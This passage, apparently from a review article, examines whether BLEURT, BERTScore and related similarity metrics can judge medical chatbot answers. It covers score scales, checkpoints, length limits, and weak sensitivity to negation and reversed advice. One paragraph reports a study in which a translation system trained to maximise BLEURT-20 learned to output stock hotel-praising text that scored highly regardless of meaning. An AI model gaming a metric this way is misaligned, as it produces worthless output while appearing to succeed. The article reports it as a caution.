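| BERTScore with RoBERTa-large | 58.0 |
| BLEURT without the synthetic pairs | 59.8 |
| BLEURT | 62.5 |

With a τ of 0.625, BLEURT puts about 81% of pairs in the same order as the human raters, compared with 79% for the better version of BERTScore. The difference is larger, at 9.2 points, when both metrics use BERT-large, which means that much of BERTScore's strength in this comparison comes from its newer encoder. MoverScore had results for only five of the languages, on which it averaged 52.3 and BLEURT averaged 60.7.

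BLEURT's lead was smaller in later years. On the 2018 translations, it scored 35.6 and BERTScore with RoBERTa scored 32.9. In 2019, they scored 33.8 and 32.0. On the competition's official measure, which ignores pairs of translations with similar ratings, both scored 33.6 in 2019.

BLEURT also had the advantage in all these tests of having trained on ratings of the same kind of text from earlier rounds of the same competition. BERTScore used such ratings only to choose a layer. BLEURT would not have this advantage on medical answers unless someone collected ratings of them.

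### Drift in quality and subject

A learned metric may fail on text unlike its training examples. Sellam and colleagues were particularly concerned with quality drift, which happens when systems improve and a metric trained on mediocre output has to judge good output a few years later.

To imitate this, they sorted the WMT17 ratings into ten equal-sized bins, from worst to best, and kept each translation from bin *B* with probability 1/*B*^α for training and 1/(11 − *B*)^α for testing. At α = 0, every translation is kept. At α = 1, the training set contains every translation from the worst bin but only a tenth of those from the best, and the reverse is true of the test set. At α = 3, the most extreme setting, only 11.9% of the training examples remain. Nearly all of them are bad translations, while nearly all the test translations are excellent.

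Every metric's scores matched the human ratings less closely as the test translations improved, because good translations are hard to tell apart. Without the synthetic stage, BLEURT fell below BERTScore at a training skew of α = 1 and below BLEU at 1.5. With the synthetic stage, it fell below them only at α = 3. Synthetic training therefore protects against moderate drift. But current language models write much better than the translation systems of 2015 to 2018, and the experiment cannot show where their answers would fall on the α scale.

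In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) checked how often metrics and human raters ranked the same system higher in 6,530 pairs of translation systems. BLEURT-20, the current version, agreed with the raters on 82.1% of pairs evaluated from 2019 to 2021 and on 69.8% of those from 2022 and 2023. BLEU, which isn't trained on ratings, fell by almost the same amount, from 73.9% to 61.3%. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that newer systems are closer in quality, and also mention new subject areas and a change in how people rated the translations as possible reasons. The drop therefore can't be attributed to BLEURT's training alone.

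To test BLEURT on a different subject, Sellam and colleagues used WebNLG, a set of short, system-generated descriptions of database entries such as buildings and artists. People had rated 4,677 of these for meaning, grammar and fluency. BLEURT did about as well as BERTScore without training on any of the ratings. A version trained on the synthetic pairs but not on news translations became competitive after training on as few as 836 WebNLG ratings. This is encouraging for adapting BLEURT to medicine, although a one-sentence description of a building is much easier to check than advice on a drug.

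### What the numbers mean

The scale of a BLEURT score depends on which checkpoint (trained copy of the model) produced it. The table lists the main checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Layers | Language | Token limit, both texts together | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-Tiny | 2 | English | 128 or 512 | Standardized ratings |
| BLEURT-Base | 12 | English | 128 or 512 | Standardized ratings |
| BLEURT-Large | 24 | English | 128 or 512 | Standardized ratings |
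| BLEURT-20 | 32 | Many | 512 | Roughly 0 to 1 |

The older English checkpoints were trained to predict ratings that the WMT organisers had standardized for each annotator. Standardizing subtracts the annotator's average rating and divides by their standard deviation, which removes differences between strict and lenient annotators. For an annotator with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 15, a rating of 85 becomes 1 and a rating of 55 becomes −1.

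On this scale, a score of 0 means about as good as an average news translation, and worse text should score below 0. The scale has no fixed maximum. In an example from Hugging Face, whose software many researchers use to run metrics, two pairs of identical sentences score 1.03 and 1.04. In notes for the older checkpoints, Google Research advises users to compare scores with one another and not to interpret their absolute values.

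BLEURT-20 scores are easier to interpret. According to Google Research, a score of 0 indicates a random output and 1 a perfect one, though scores sometimes fall outside that range. The developers' page *BLEURT Checkpoints* says the model was trained on about 430,000 rated translations from 2015 to 2019 and about 160,000 synthetic pairs. Some of the synthetic candidates are exact copies of the reference and others are strings of randomly chosen tokens, which probably explains the endpoints of the scale.

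A BLEURT score near 0 represents gibberish, so a wrong medical answer in good English may score well above 0. This baseline is even lower than BERTScore's rescaled zero, which represents unrelated sentences. A BLEURT score of 0.5 does not mean that half the answer is correct.

Even gibberish doesn't always score near 0. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained an English-to-German translation system to maximise its BLEURT-20 score. The score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. For more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences, the system produced one of two nearly identical passages praising a hotel's location and staff. One of these passages scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against an English sentence about sunshine. Yan and colleagues saw no such collapse when they trained systems to translate into English. Their result is mainly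 a warning against training a medical chatbot to maximise BLEURT, since such training can exploit errors in the metric that ordinary answers would rarely expose.

### Differences between checkpoints

Scores from different checkpoints are not comparable, because each checkpoint is a separate model. Two medical papers that use different checkpoints might report averages of −0.2 and 0.5 for answers of equal quality.

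BLEURT-20 also differs from the original in its training. *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English* (Sellam, Pu and colleagues, 2020) reports inconclusive results from trying the synthetic stage in several languages, and moves straight from general language training to human ratings. *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (Pu, Chung and colleagues, 2021) uses the same method with RemBERT, a larger encoder trained on 104 languages, and this work led to BLEURT-20. The version Google now recommends therefore appears not to have been trained on the entailment signal, the one most likely to teach it about contradictions.

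If users don't name a checkpoint, Google's software loads a version of BLEURT-Tiny meant for testing, which Google Research calls very inaccurate. Kocmi and colleagues found that its scores favored the same translation system as human raters in 69.9% of pairs, compared with 70.3% for BLEU and 78.6% for BLEURT-20. BLEURT-Tiny did beat BLEU on a smaller set of systems from 2023, though.

Hugging Face's software loads BLEURT-Base with a 128-token limit by default and displays a warning. Its documentation, *Metric Card for BLEURT*, is less reliable. It names BLEURT-Tiny as the default, suggests starting with it, and puts every score between 0 and about 1. A paper that reports "BLEURT" without a checkpoint may have used any of these models.

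The checkpoint also determines how large a score difference must be to be meaningful. Kocmi and colleagues estimated how far apart two translation systems' scores must be for human raters to agree with the metric 80% of the time. With scores multiplied by 100, the gap was 3.43 points for the default checkpoint and 1.07 for BLEURT-20. These thresholds apply to averages over many translated sentences and may not hold for medical answers.

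BLEURT-20 is slower than BERTScore. It takes 3.8 minutes per 1,000 pairs on a graphics card without optimisation, so the 2,800 answers in Soni and Demner-Fushman's study would take about 11 minutes. Google also offers smaller models that imitate BLEURT-20. The 12-layer model is about three times faster, and its agreement with human ratings of translations into English drops only from 0.228 to 0.219. Scores from the smaller and full models shouldn't be mixed.

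### Long answers

BLEURT's length limit is stricter than BERTScore's because it covers the reference and the candidate together, and the software cuts off any text beyond it. Markers take up three tokens, so the 512-token limit leaves 509 for the two texts. If they are equally long, each can have about 254 tokens, or just under 200 words of ordinary English. Under the 128-token limit, each can have about 62 tokens, or fewer than 50 words.

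In *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (2023), Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues found that 31% of the summaries in their main collection of clinical notes had more than 512 tokens, even before adding a reference. When they retrained BLEURT on clinical notes, they had to work one section at a time. *ACI-BENCH* (2023), a benchmark for automatically written notes of doctor's visits, also applies BLEURT and BERTScore only to separate parts of a note.

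A chatbot's answer is harder to divide because it has no standard sections. Researchers who use BLEURT on such answers should at least report how many exceeded the length limit.

### Adequacy, fluency and the choice of raters

Translation researchers distinguish adequacy (whether a text conveys the right meaning) from fluency (whether it reads well). Most of the ratings used to train BLEURT were meant to measure adequacy. Annotators rated how much they agreed that a translation adequately expressed the meaning of the reference.

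Google Research cautions that these ratings correlate strongly with fluency in practice. The synthetic training data makes the two even harder to separate. For example, deleting random words makes a sentence both less complete and less grammatical.

A poor translation system often gets the meaning and the grammar wrong in the same sentence. If clumsy sentences in the training data usually have low ratings, a regression model can predict many ratings fairly well from clumsiness alone.

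Relying on fluency to judge quality stops working when nearly all the text is fluent, as it is with current chatbots. Suppose the reference is "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin, because it raises the risk of bleeding." One candidate is "No take ibuprofen if warfarin, can bleeding more." Another is "You can safely take ibuprofen with warfarin, because it does not raise the risk of bleeding." The second is dangerous, but a metric that relies partly on fluency may give it too much credit because it reads better than the first, which is clumsy but gives the right advice. Google Research's caution means that a high BLEURT score is weak evidence that a well-written answer is correct, though it doesn't show how large this effect is or that BLEURT would rank these two candidates wrongly.

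Even a cleaner measure of adequacy would not measure medical correctness. The annotators compared a translation with a reference without needing to know whether the reference was true. Someone with no medical training can see that two sentences about warfarin disagree. But when a candidate gives a dose that the reference doesn't mention, only someone with medical knowledge can tell whether it is helpful, harmless or dangerous.

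To predict correctness or safety, BLEURT would therefore need to be trained on clinicians' ratings. On WebNLG, 836 ratings were enough to make BLEURT competitive. Collecting that many from clinicians would take about 55 hours at about four minutes per answer, the rate in Bologna and colleagues' study, or about 166 hours if three clinicians rated each answer. Medical answers vary more than WebNLG's descriptions, so BLEURT would probably need more ratings.

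The clinicians' instructions would also matter. Ben Abacha and colleagues used quality scores from medical experts, who deducted points for spelling, grammar and style as well as for clinical errors. A model trained on such scores can again learn to reward good writing. To prevent this, clinicians would have to rate correctness separately from style, and the training set would need many well-written but wrong answers.

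## Three views of what the scores are good for

Researchers disagree about what a similarity score shows about a medical answer. Some treat the scores as an easy way to compare systems once clinicians have written reference answers. Critics object that an answer can be close to the reference and still be medically wrong. Others think the metrics are sound in principle but rely on models trained on the wrong text, and that medical training data can fix this. Some research teams hold more than one of these views.

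### A cheap proxy for comparing systems

Supporters argue that the metrics save clinicians' time. A clinician writes the reference answer to a question once, and researchers can use it to score any number of systems, whereas a human rating applies to only one answer. The hospitalization study by Soni and Demner-Fushman had one clinician-written reference for each of its 100 cases, but rating the 28 systems' replies on three qualities took 25,200 human judgments. A 29th system would need another 900 judgments but no new references.

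Writing a reference takes longer than rating a reply, but even at an hour each, 100 references would take less than a fifth of the roughly 560 hours needed to rate all the replies.

Because scoring is fast, developers can repeat it after every change to a system and notice when an update makes the answers worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest using BERTScore during training to decide when to stop. BERTScore takes about three times as long as BLEU, but still only seconds for a typical test set. The same two texts with the same settings also get the same score every time, whereas a doctor may rate an answer differently a week later.

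Privacy is another advantage. A hospital can run BERTScore on one ordinary graphics card, so patients' messages never leave its own computers. Liu, McCoy and colleagues noted in *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* (2024) that only hospitals working with Microsoft and Epic, a medical records company, could use OpenAI's models on patient information under US privacy law. But a hospital can also run an LLM judge locally if the model's weights are downloadable, though this takes much more computing power.

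Supporters usually make modest claims for the metrics. Soni and Demner-Fushman want to use them to screen and compare systems, with experts still reviewing ambiguous or high-risk answers.

### Similarity is not correctness

Critics point out that the scores can be too low for a correct answer that differs from the reference and too high for a dangerous answer that resembles it.

In Liu and colleagues' study, a patient who couldn't sleep asked for an over-the-counter remedy. The doctor suggested 6 to 9 mg of melatonin, while a language model trained on the hospital's messages suggested 3 to 5 mg and asked about the patient's sleep. The physicians who reviewed the replies favored the model's, and one of them worried about the high dose in the doctor's. With the doctor's reply as the reference, a metric sensitive to the difference in dose would penalize the better answer.

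*MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) illustrates the opposite error with the reference "50000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine" and the candidate "5 Ukrainian soldiers wounded in Russia". The sentences are very similar in topic and vocabulary, but the candidate gets almost everything wrong. Chen and Eger argue that researchers adopted semantic similarity to solve BLEU's problem with differences in wording, and that similarity does not define a good text. They call the search for better ways of matching tokens a "dead-end". They propose equivalence instead, meaning that the candidate and the reference each imply the other.

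Equivalence is a better test for translation than for question answering. The one-line reply that the 88-year-old woman had a lung infection is correct, but it would fail a strict test of equivalence with the clinician's longer reply because it doesn't imply that she had a chest X-ray. It would be fairer to test whether a medical answer includes the essential advice and contradicts nothing in the reference.

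Ruan, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of accuracy, quality, and readability of information on hypothyroidism*, considered BERTScore for their study of three chatbots but chose ratings by two thyroid specialists, because "mere similarity is insufficient" for judging medical accuracy. They wanted to know whether a chatbot could distinguish treatments the guideline strongly recommends from those it advises against. The guideline recommends the hormone L-T4 as the main treatment and advises against L-T3 alone. An answer that reversed the two would keep nearly all the guideline's vocabulary. *MedMeta* (2026), a benchmark in which models draw conclusions from sets of medical studies, uses an LLM judge with a scoring guide because a false conclusion can also look very much like the reference.

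Ruan and colleagues do see a use for BERTScore in checking whether a simplified medical text has kept the meaning of the original. The original is the standard in that task, so similarity to it is much closer to what the researcher wants to measure.

Supporters can reply that such examples show which errors are possible, but not how often they occur with real systems or whether they favor one system over another. They can also supply several references per question, as Yim and colleagues do, although extra references do not help when an answer nearly copies a reference but gives the wrong dose.

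### The right idea with the wrong training

BERTScore's usual encoders were trained on general text, and BLEURT was trained to rate text using news translations. Researchers who want to repair the metrics think this training explains much of the metrics' trouble with medical answers.

The simplest fix is to change the encoder. In *MedGEN-Bench*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025) compute BERTScore with PubMedBERT, a biomedical encoder. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) uses an encoder trained from scratch on biomedical papers and hospital notes, whose own tokeniser should split fewer drug names into pieces. *RadEval* (2025), a collection of metrics for radiology reports, includes a radiology version of BERTScore as well as the general one.

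Ben Abacha and colleagues changed the weights instead, because leaving out a critical fact is a more serious failure in a clinical note than in an ordinary summary. Their MedBERTScore gives words with a medical meaning twice the weight of other words. As printed, the precision formula divides by the number of tokens rather than their total weight, so a candidate full of medical terms can outscore a plainly worded one that matches the reference equally well. This would be a drawback for answers to patients.

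Metrics may need new training examples to handle negation. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, argue that language models give too little weight to the word "not" and that metrics built on them have the same weakness. To train NegBLEURT, they assembled 68,780 sentence pairs. Half pair a sentence with its negation, with a target score of 0, and half are paraphrases, with a target of 1. They added 9,264 rated news translations so that the metric would still detect other kinds of error. The negated sentences come mostly from Wikipedia claims and online reviews, so medical negations such as "no evidence of pneumonia" may need their own examples.

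Entailment data can serve a similar purpose. *StethoLM* (2026), which presents a model that answers questions about heart and lung recordings, computes BERTScore with an encoder tuned on entailment data, in the hope of separating terms such as "systolic murmur" and "diastolic murmur", which refer to different phases of the heartbeat. But BERTScore, like MoverScore, uses only the encoder's embeddings, not its prediction of whether one sentence entails another. Chen and Eger criticize MoverScore for this indirect use of entailment and compute their score from the prediction itself. They reject similarity but keep automatic comparison with a reference. An entailment model for medical text can learn from MedNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on hospital notes and labelled by clinicians.

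The most direct fix is to train the metric on expert ratings. Ben Abacha and colleagues produced ClinicalBLEURT by training BLEURT further on 17,852 pairs of note sections from 6,367 patient visits, using error scores from expert reviewers. Zhang and colleagues warn that metrics trained on ratings are costly and may work poorly on new subjects. ClinicalBLEURT's training notes came from family medicine and orthopaedics, and a chatbot's advice on pregnancy differs from these in subject and form. Retraining also doesn't correct mistakes in the reference answer.

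### How medical papers report the scores

Some papers present BERTScore as a main result. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical knowledge representation enhancement in large language models through clinical tokens optimization*, pair it with ratings from an LLM judge and call the combination a "new paradigm" for evaluating text. *Efficient and accurate medical AI* pairs it with ROUGE-L, on the grounds that the two together cover meaning and structure, but neither metric measures whether a statement is true.

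*StethoLM* also reports BERTScore in its main table, but alongside accuracy as judged by GPT-5, and warns that similarity does not guarantee a valid diagnosis. Because fluent medical text can score above 40% with no information about the patient's heart or lungs, the table includes a model that received the question without the recording, a useful baseline that few papers provide.

The *StethoLM* team also used BERTScore in training. They had their model write five answers to each question in a set, then trained it to prefer the answer with the highest BERTScore over the one with the lowest. This did not improve the model. The failure may have other causes, but the method relies on BERTScore to judge individual answers, which most supporters do not claim it can do.

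*MedRECT* (2025), a benchmark for correcting errors in clinical texts, averages ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT-20 and also reports each separately. A model that fails to notice an error gets 0 on all three. *MedRECT* does not rescale BERTScore, so even a poor correction probably gets a high BERTScore. The average may therefore depend more on whether a model notices an error than on how well it corrects it.

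Other papers give the scores a smaller role. Yang, Yan and their co-authors report BERTScore separately from an LLM judge's ratings, and they had medical experts check 1,000 of the judge's cases. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reports BERTScore but calls it an "imperfect proxy for clinical quality". It also uses an LLM judge, which the researchers compared with the verdicts of two final-year medical students.

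It is hard to say how common each practice is. In *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 13 studies of models that work with medical images used BERTScore, and that study also used human experts. They caution that these studies do not represent the whole field.

### A correlation borrowed from translation

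Liu and colleagues trained two models to draft replies to patients' messages at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Four primary care physicians rated the drafts for ten messages without knowing who or what had written them. In the introduction, Liu and colleagues list these ratings as an advantage over BERTScore, which measures similarity to a doctor's reply rather than accuracy or usefulness. In the methods section, however, they justify BERTScore by its "excellent correlation with human judgment" for both sentences and systems, and cite only Zhang and colleagues' original paper.

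Zhang and colleagues measured BERTScore's correlation with human judgments on translations and photo captions, not on answers to patients. Even for translation, "excellent" overstates the correlation for single sentences, which was much weaker than for whole systems.

The human raters also judged different things. Translation raters judged how well a text conveyed the meaning of a reference, whereas Liu and colleagues' physicians rated empathy, responsiveness, accuracy and usefulness. A metric could agree closely with the translation raters and still be a poor measure of these four qualities.

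The references were real replies from the medical center, and some were poor standards for comparison. One reply, to a carrier of an inherited iron disorder, mentions the patient's recent liver tests, which were not given to the models. Another, to a patient with COVID-19, is mostly a question about when the symptoms began. The physicians tended to disagree that the real replies would be useful as templates, and only one of the 20 top-rated replies came from a doctor.

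BERTScore and the physicians also ranked Liu and colleagues' two models differently. CLAIR-Short, trained on the center's own messages, had an average F1 of 0.85, while CLAIR-Long, also trained on longer replies that ChatGPT had rewritten, had 0.83. The physicians rated CLAIR-Long significantly higher for empathy, accuracy and usefulness. Both models had a recall of 0.84, so the gap in F1 came from precision, which was 0.87 for CLAIR-Short and 0.82 for CLAIR-Long. CLAIR-Long's replies were about eight times as long, and the additional explanations that the physicians valued probably lowered its score. Two models and ten messages are too few to show that BERTScore generally ranks systems wrongly, but the result doesn't support the borrowed claim.

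*BioPars* also relies on evidence from a different setting to support its use of BLEURT. It applies the metric to Persian biomedical text and states that BLEURT's pre-training ensures robustness to changes of subject. Sellam and colleagues' evidence for this came from English text on other subjects, and the multilingual BLEURT-20 appears not to have had that kind of pre-training.

### Questions that divide the views

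Edits that reverse the meaning of an answer test the critics' case most clearly. If the score barely changes when "take" becomes "do not take", the metric cannot check whether advice is correct. Researchers who favor retraining expect that training on the right examples will fix this. Supporters of the metrics can accept the criticism and still argue that answers from real systems rarely differ only by a "not".

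Supporters who use the scores only to compare systems can accept weak agreement with clinicians on single answers, but they need the rankings to be right. To test the rankings, researchers need many systems and separate human ratings for each quality, because a metric might rank systems correctly for relevance but not for accuracy.

Harm is a harder test because dangerous answers may be rare. Suppose two of a system's 100 answers are dangerous and each scores 0.05 points lower as a result. The system's average falls by only 0.001, which is too little to notice. A hospital that looks only at averages could therefore miss the danger even when the metric detects it to some extent.

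A flawed metric may be worth using if nothing better is affordable, but there is less reason to use it if scores from a retrained metric or an LLM judge match clinicians' ratings more closely at a reasonable cost. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would score the same answers with each one and check the scores against the same clinicians' ratings.

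## Paraphrase, negation and small changes that reverse the advice

A metric for medical answers should score a correct answer highly even when its wording differs from the reference, and should give a lower score to an answer that reverses the advice. BERTScore handles rewording better than BLEU and ROUGE, but it can still score a near-copy of the reference with one fatal error above a correct answer in different words. Most of the evidence comes from translated news, tweets and restaurant reviews. The medical evidence is mainly from radiology reports, not from answers to patients.

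### Rewording and word order

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on two collections of sentence pairs. The first contains pairs of questions from Quora, some duplicates and some merely related. The second, PAWS, contains pairs made by swapping words, so the two sentences share nearly all their words. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes "Flights from Florida to New York". A medical equivalent would be "switch from warfarin to apixaban" and "switch from apixaban to warfarin".

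The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair of paraphrases scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Quora pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| METEOR | 0.755 | 0.532 |
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| BERT trained to spot paraphrases in Quora pairs | 0.963 | 0.351 |
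| The same, trained on PAWS pairs as well | – | 0.831 |

BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L do little better than guessing on PAWS because a swap leaves the words unchanged. BERTScore loses much less, since a word's embedding depends on its surroundings and "Florida" after "from" differs a little from "Florida" after "to". Still, an AUC of 0.685 means that BERTScore ranks a non-paraphrase above a paraphrase in about 31% of comparisons. PAWS is also a narrow test, because a clinician and a chatbot answering the same question will differ in vocabulary and content as well as in word order.

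The last two rows, which are relevant to repairing the metrics, show that a classifier that was nearly perfect on ordinary pairs did worse than guessing on swapped pairs. Its performance recovered once its training data included swapped pairs.

Two studies tested how rewording radiology reports affects metric scores. In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) replaced words with synonyms in reports on MRI scans of the lower spine, which lowered BERTScore by 6.6% and BLEU by 14.2%. In *CTEST-METRIC*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) had a language model rephrase chest CT reports from seven systems without changing the findings. Scores on BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore fell by 1% to 49%, depending on the metric and the system.

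BERTScore was more sensitive to extra text. It fell by 11.5%, almost as much as BLEU, when Palau and colleagues added standard headers or repeated sentences, neither of which changes the clinical meaning. The headers probably lowered precision, and a chatbot's opening words of sympathy or closing disclaimer could also lower the precision of a correct answer.

### Why one word barely changes the score

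Reversals are hard to detect partly because words that fit the same gaps in sentences tend to have similar embeddings. Opposites often do, since a drug can "raise" or "lower" blood pressure, and a scan can show that a tumour has "grown" or "shrunk". Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues (2021), in *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems*, give the example of a tweet that reads "What is this amount of happiness, I don't understand!" An automatic translation replaced "happiness" with "anger" and scored 0.85 on BERTScore. When they plotted BERT's embeddings for the two sentences, the two nouns lay close together.

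BERT can overlook the word "not". In their review of earlier work, Anschütz and colleagues describe an experiment by Allyson Ettinger in which BERT had to complete statements about what category a thing belongs to. It gave the same category whether or not the statement contained "not", completing both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found much the same, but BERT got the completions right after it was trained to classify negated statements. This suggests that BERT can learn to use the word, although its ordinary training does little to encourage this.

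Averaging makes the problem worse. Suppose a 60-token reference answer tells a patient to take a drug, and a candidate copies the answer but inserts "not". With invented but plausible cosines, the 60 copied tokens match their counterparts at 0.99, and "not" has a best match of 0.80. Then

Recall = 0.99

Precision = (60 × 0.99 + 0.80) / 61 = 0.987

F1 = 0.988

If the best cosine similarities for a correct paraphrase average 0.93 in both directions, its F1 is 0.93. The answer that reverses the advice scores almost 0.06 higher. Rescaling with a baseline of 0.83 only widens the gap, giving the reversed answer 0.93 and the paraphrase 0.59.

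Recall stays high because every reference token still has a match. The copied tokens match at 0.99 rather than 1 because "not" slightly alters the embeddings of the words around it. Even if five neighbouring tokens dropped to 0.95, F1 would be 0.985.

The poor match for "not" itself lowers the score less in a longer text. It would lower F1 by about 0.014 in a six-token sentence, but it lowers F1 by less than 0.002 in the 60-token answer. Tests on single sentences may therefore make BERTScore look more sensitive to negation than it would be on a chatbot's full answer.

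MoverScore has the same weakness, although it matches the texts as a whole. If all tokens in a text have equal weight, "not" carries 1/61 of the candidate's weight. Embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so "not" adds at most 0.03 to the transport cost. The reversed answer would have a total transport cost of 0.17 or less, compared with about 0.37 for the correct paraphrase, and a lower cost means a closer match. Weighting by idf would usually shrink the contribution of "not" further.

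BLEURT has no such averaging step, but it can also give too little weight to a negation. In an example from Anschütz and colleagues, a sentence that both rewords and negates its reference still scores 0.67 on BLEURT-20, where a perfect match would score about 1.

### Two test designs with opposite results

In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) found evidence that BERTScore and BLEURT may detect small changes that reverse meaning. They took 1,000 machine translations into English, mostly of news and informational text, and made up to 35 damaged copies of each, with one change per copy. They then checked whether each metric scored the original translation above the damaged copy. For critical errors, which include negations, antonyms and wrong numbers, BERTScore scored the original higher 98.1% of the time, BLEURT-20 98.8% and BLEU 80.3%.

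Chen and Eger used a harder test and got very different results. A metric has to score a correct paraphrase of the reference above a near-copy with an error. For the reference "Emerging economies will remain weak", the paraphrase is "Emerging markets will remain weak" and the near-copy is "Emerging economies won't remain weak". In another case, the paraphrase spells out "one hundred billion dollars" while the near-copy changes $100 billion to $814 billion. BERTScore, MoverScore, BLEU and ROUGE all performed at chance level or below. Chen and Eger argue that recent metrics look robust on DEMETR because of how it sets up its comparisons.

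The invented example above is consistent with both results. DEMETR tests only whether damaging a text lowers its score. Adding "not" to the copied answer lowers its score from 1 to 0.988, so BERTScore would pass. But it would fail Chen and Eger's test, because 0.988 is still higher than the paraphrase's 0.93.

Answers from real systems fit neither design exactly, since a wrong answer is rarely a near-copy of the reference. More often, correct and incorrect answers both differ from the reference in wording. The size of the penalty for a reversal therefore matters more than whether there is one. If correct answers to a question scored anywhere from 0.90 to 0.95 because of wording alone, a penalty of 0.012 would be hard to distinguish from that variation.

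Karpinska and colleagues also measured how much each kind of error lowers the score. They divided the drop by the drop from replacing the translation with an almost empty string, so a ratio of 1 means that the error lowers the score as much as having no translation. For BERTScore, a wrong number had a ratio of 0.044 and a wrong gender 0.067, while putting the whole sentence in lower case had a ratio of 0.33, more than seven times the ratio for a wrong number. Negation had a ratio of 0.21, still below that for lower case. For BLEURT-20, negation had a ratio of 0.15, slightly less than the 0.17 for repeating the last word four times.

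### Other tests on general text

Anschütz and colleagues cite DEMETR among the studies in which metrics struggle to detect negation. That description fits the small penalties in DEMETR but not the 98% detection rate. Their other examples vary in strength. Leung and colleagues found that BERT-based metrics gave negated sentences high similarity scores, but they used only 20 pairs of equivalent and negated sentences. Koch and colleagues gradually introduced more errors into sentences and found that scores dropped as they removed or repeated more words, but stayed fairly high for negated sentences.

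A metric's small penalty for a change in the text is a fault only if people would penalise the change more. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) asked people how far each change should lower the score. They wrote 34 templates for altering text in six tasks, including translation and summarisation. Some changes are harmless, such as replacing "delicious" with "tasty", but others are not, such as changing "It will rain on Monday" to "It will not rain on Monday". For several of the templates, scores from the 25 metrics they tested did not match the human judgments.

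Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, edited 100 restaurant reviews by hand to compare reversals of meaning with harmless changes of the same size. For example, they changed "But the staff was so horrible to us" to "so horrible to him" in the harmless version and "so nice to us" in the reversed one. BERTScore averaged 0.85 after a reversal, no more than three points from its average after a harmless change. In one review, changing "the best" pizza to "the worst" scored 0.86, and changing "thin crusted pizza" to "thin layer pizza" scored 0.90.

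Saadany and Orăsan also found such errors in real translations of tweets. A translation that turned happiness into anger scored 0.89, while one that kept the feeling but began "My love is like clouds" instead of "Sweetie like clouds" scored 0.52. A score that low would be very unusual for unrescaled BERTScore with RoBERTa-large, so they probably used a setting with a wider range, on which 0.85 is a high score.

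The averages were more favourable to BERTScore in one part of the study. Among 1,400 English tweets machine-translated into another language and back, its average score fell steadily as the number of sentiment errors rose, while METEOR's did not. But the scores for single tweets with such errors varied widely. Saadany and colleagues later had people rate how well translations of 400 tweets conveyed the original feeling, and the highest correlation between these ratings and BLEU, METEOR or BERTScore was 0.39. They made this test deliberately hard by selecting the tweets so that three quarters contained a sentiment error.

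In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), an automated attack searched for damaging edits that BERTScore would miss. It changed "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers", and BERTScore rose by 0.28%. Because the example came from a targeted search, it shows that such errors exist but not how common they are.

*Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that replacing words can also make BERTScore and BLEURT fall further than the loss of quality justifies. In one example, BERTScore dropped from 0.325 to −0.077. Because a single-word change can have almost no effect on a score or far too much, it is risky to judge how serious an error is from the size of the drop.

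### Errors in medical text

Sharma and colleagues tested rewording and factual errors separately, so that a metric could not look good merely by ignoring every change. To test factual errors, they used a language model to insert one, two or several errors into real chest CT reports. Most of the errors involved negation or the side of the body, such as a finding in the left lung instead of the right. They then compared each altered report with the original. An unaltered report would have a BERTScore of 1.

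With several errors, BERTScore fell by only 0.02, the smallest drop among the eight metrics. GREEN, which uses a language model to count clinical errors in radiology reports, fell by 0.61. F1-RadGraph, which extracts the findings from both reports and compares them, fell by 0.40. With a single error, GREEN and F1-RadGraph fell by only 0.08 and 0.09, so specialised metrics can also penalise one mistake lightly.

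BERTScore's narrow range partly explains this contrast. If Sharma and colleagues used unrescaled scores with a baseline near 0.83, a drop of 0.02 would become about 0.12 after rescaling. In *AfriMed-QA* (2024), a benchmark of medical questions from across Africa, all the language models had BERTScores between 0.86 and 0.89, so a drop of 0.02 would be two thirds of the gap between the best and worst models. But a report with several errors would still score about 0.98, higher than nearly any correct report worded differently.

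Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently checked the language model's edits. Some of the altered reports may therefore contain fewer errors than intended. But at least some errors must have been present, because GREEN and F1-RadGraph scores fell sharply on the same reports.

Palau and colleagues measured how different errors in spine reports affected BERTScore. Reversing the negations lowered the score by 6.6%, the same as harmless synonyms did. Moving a finding to the wrong level of the spine, such as from L4-L5 to L2-L3, lowered it by 5.3%, and exchanging medical terms lowered it by 5.5%. Harmless headers and repetition lowered it by 11.5%, more than any of these changes.

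The results for medical terms are hard to interpret because some of the changes are questionably labelled as harmless or harmful. Palau and colleagues count "disc protrusion" as a synonym of "disc bulge", although radiologists usually treat a protrusion, but not a bulge, as a type of herniation. They also count exchanging "stenosis" for "narrowing" as a diagnostic error, although stenosis means narrowing. The figures for negation and spinal level don't have this problem.

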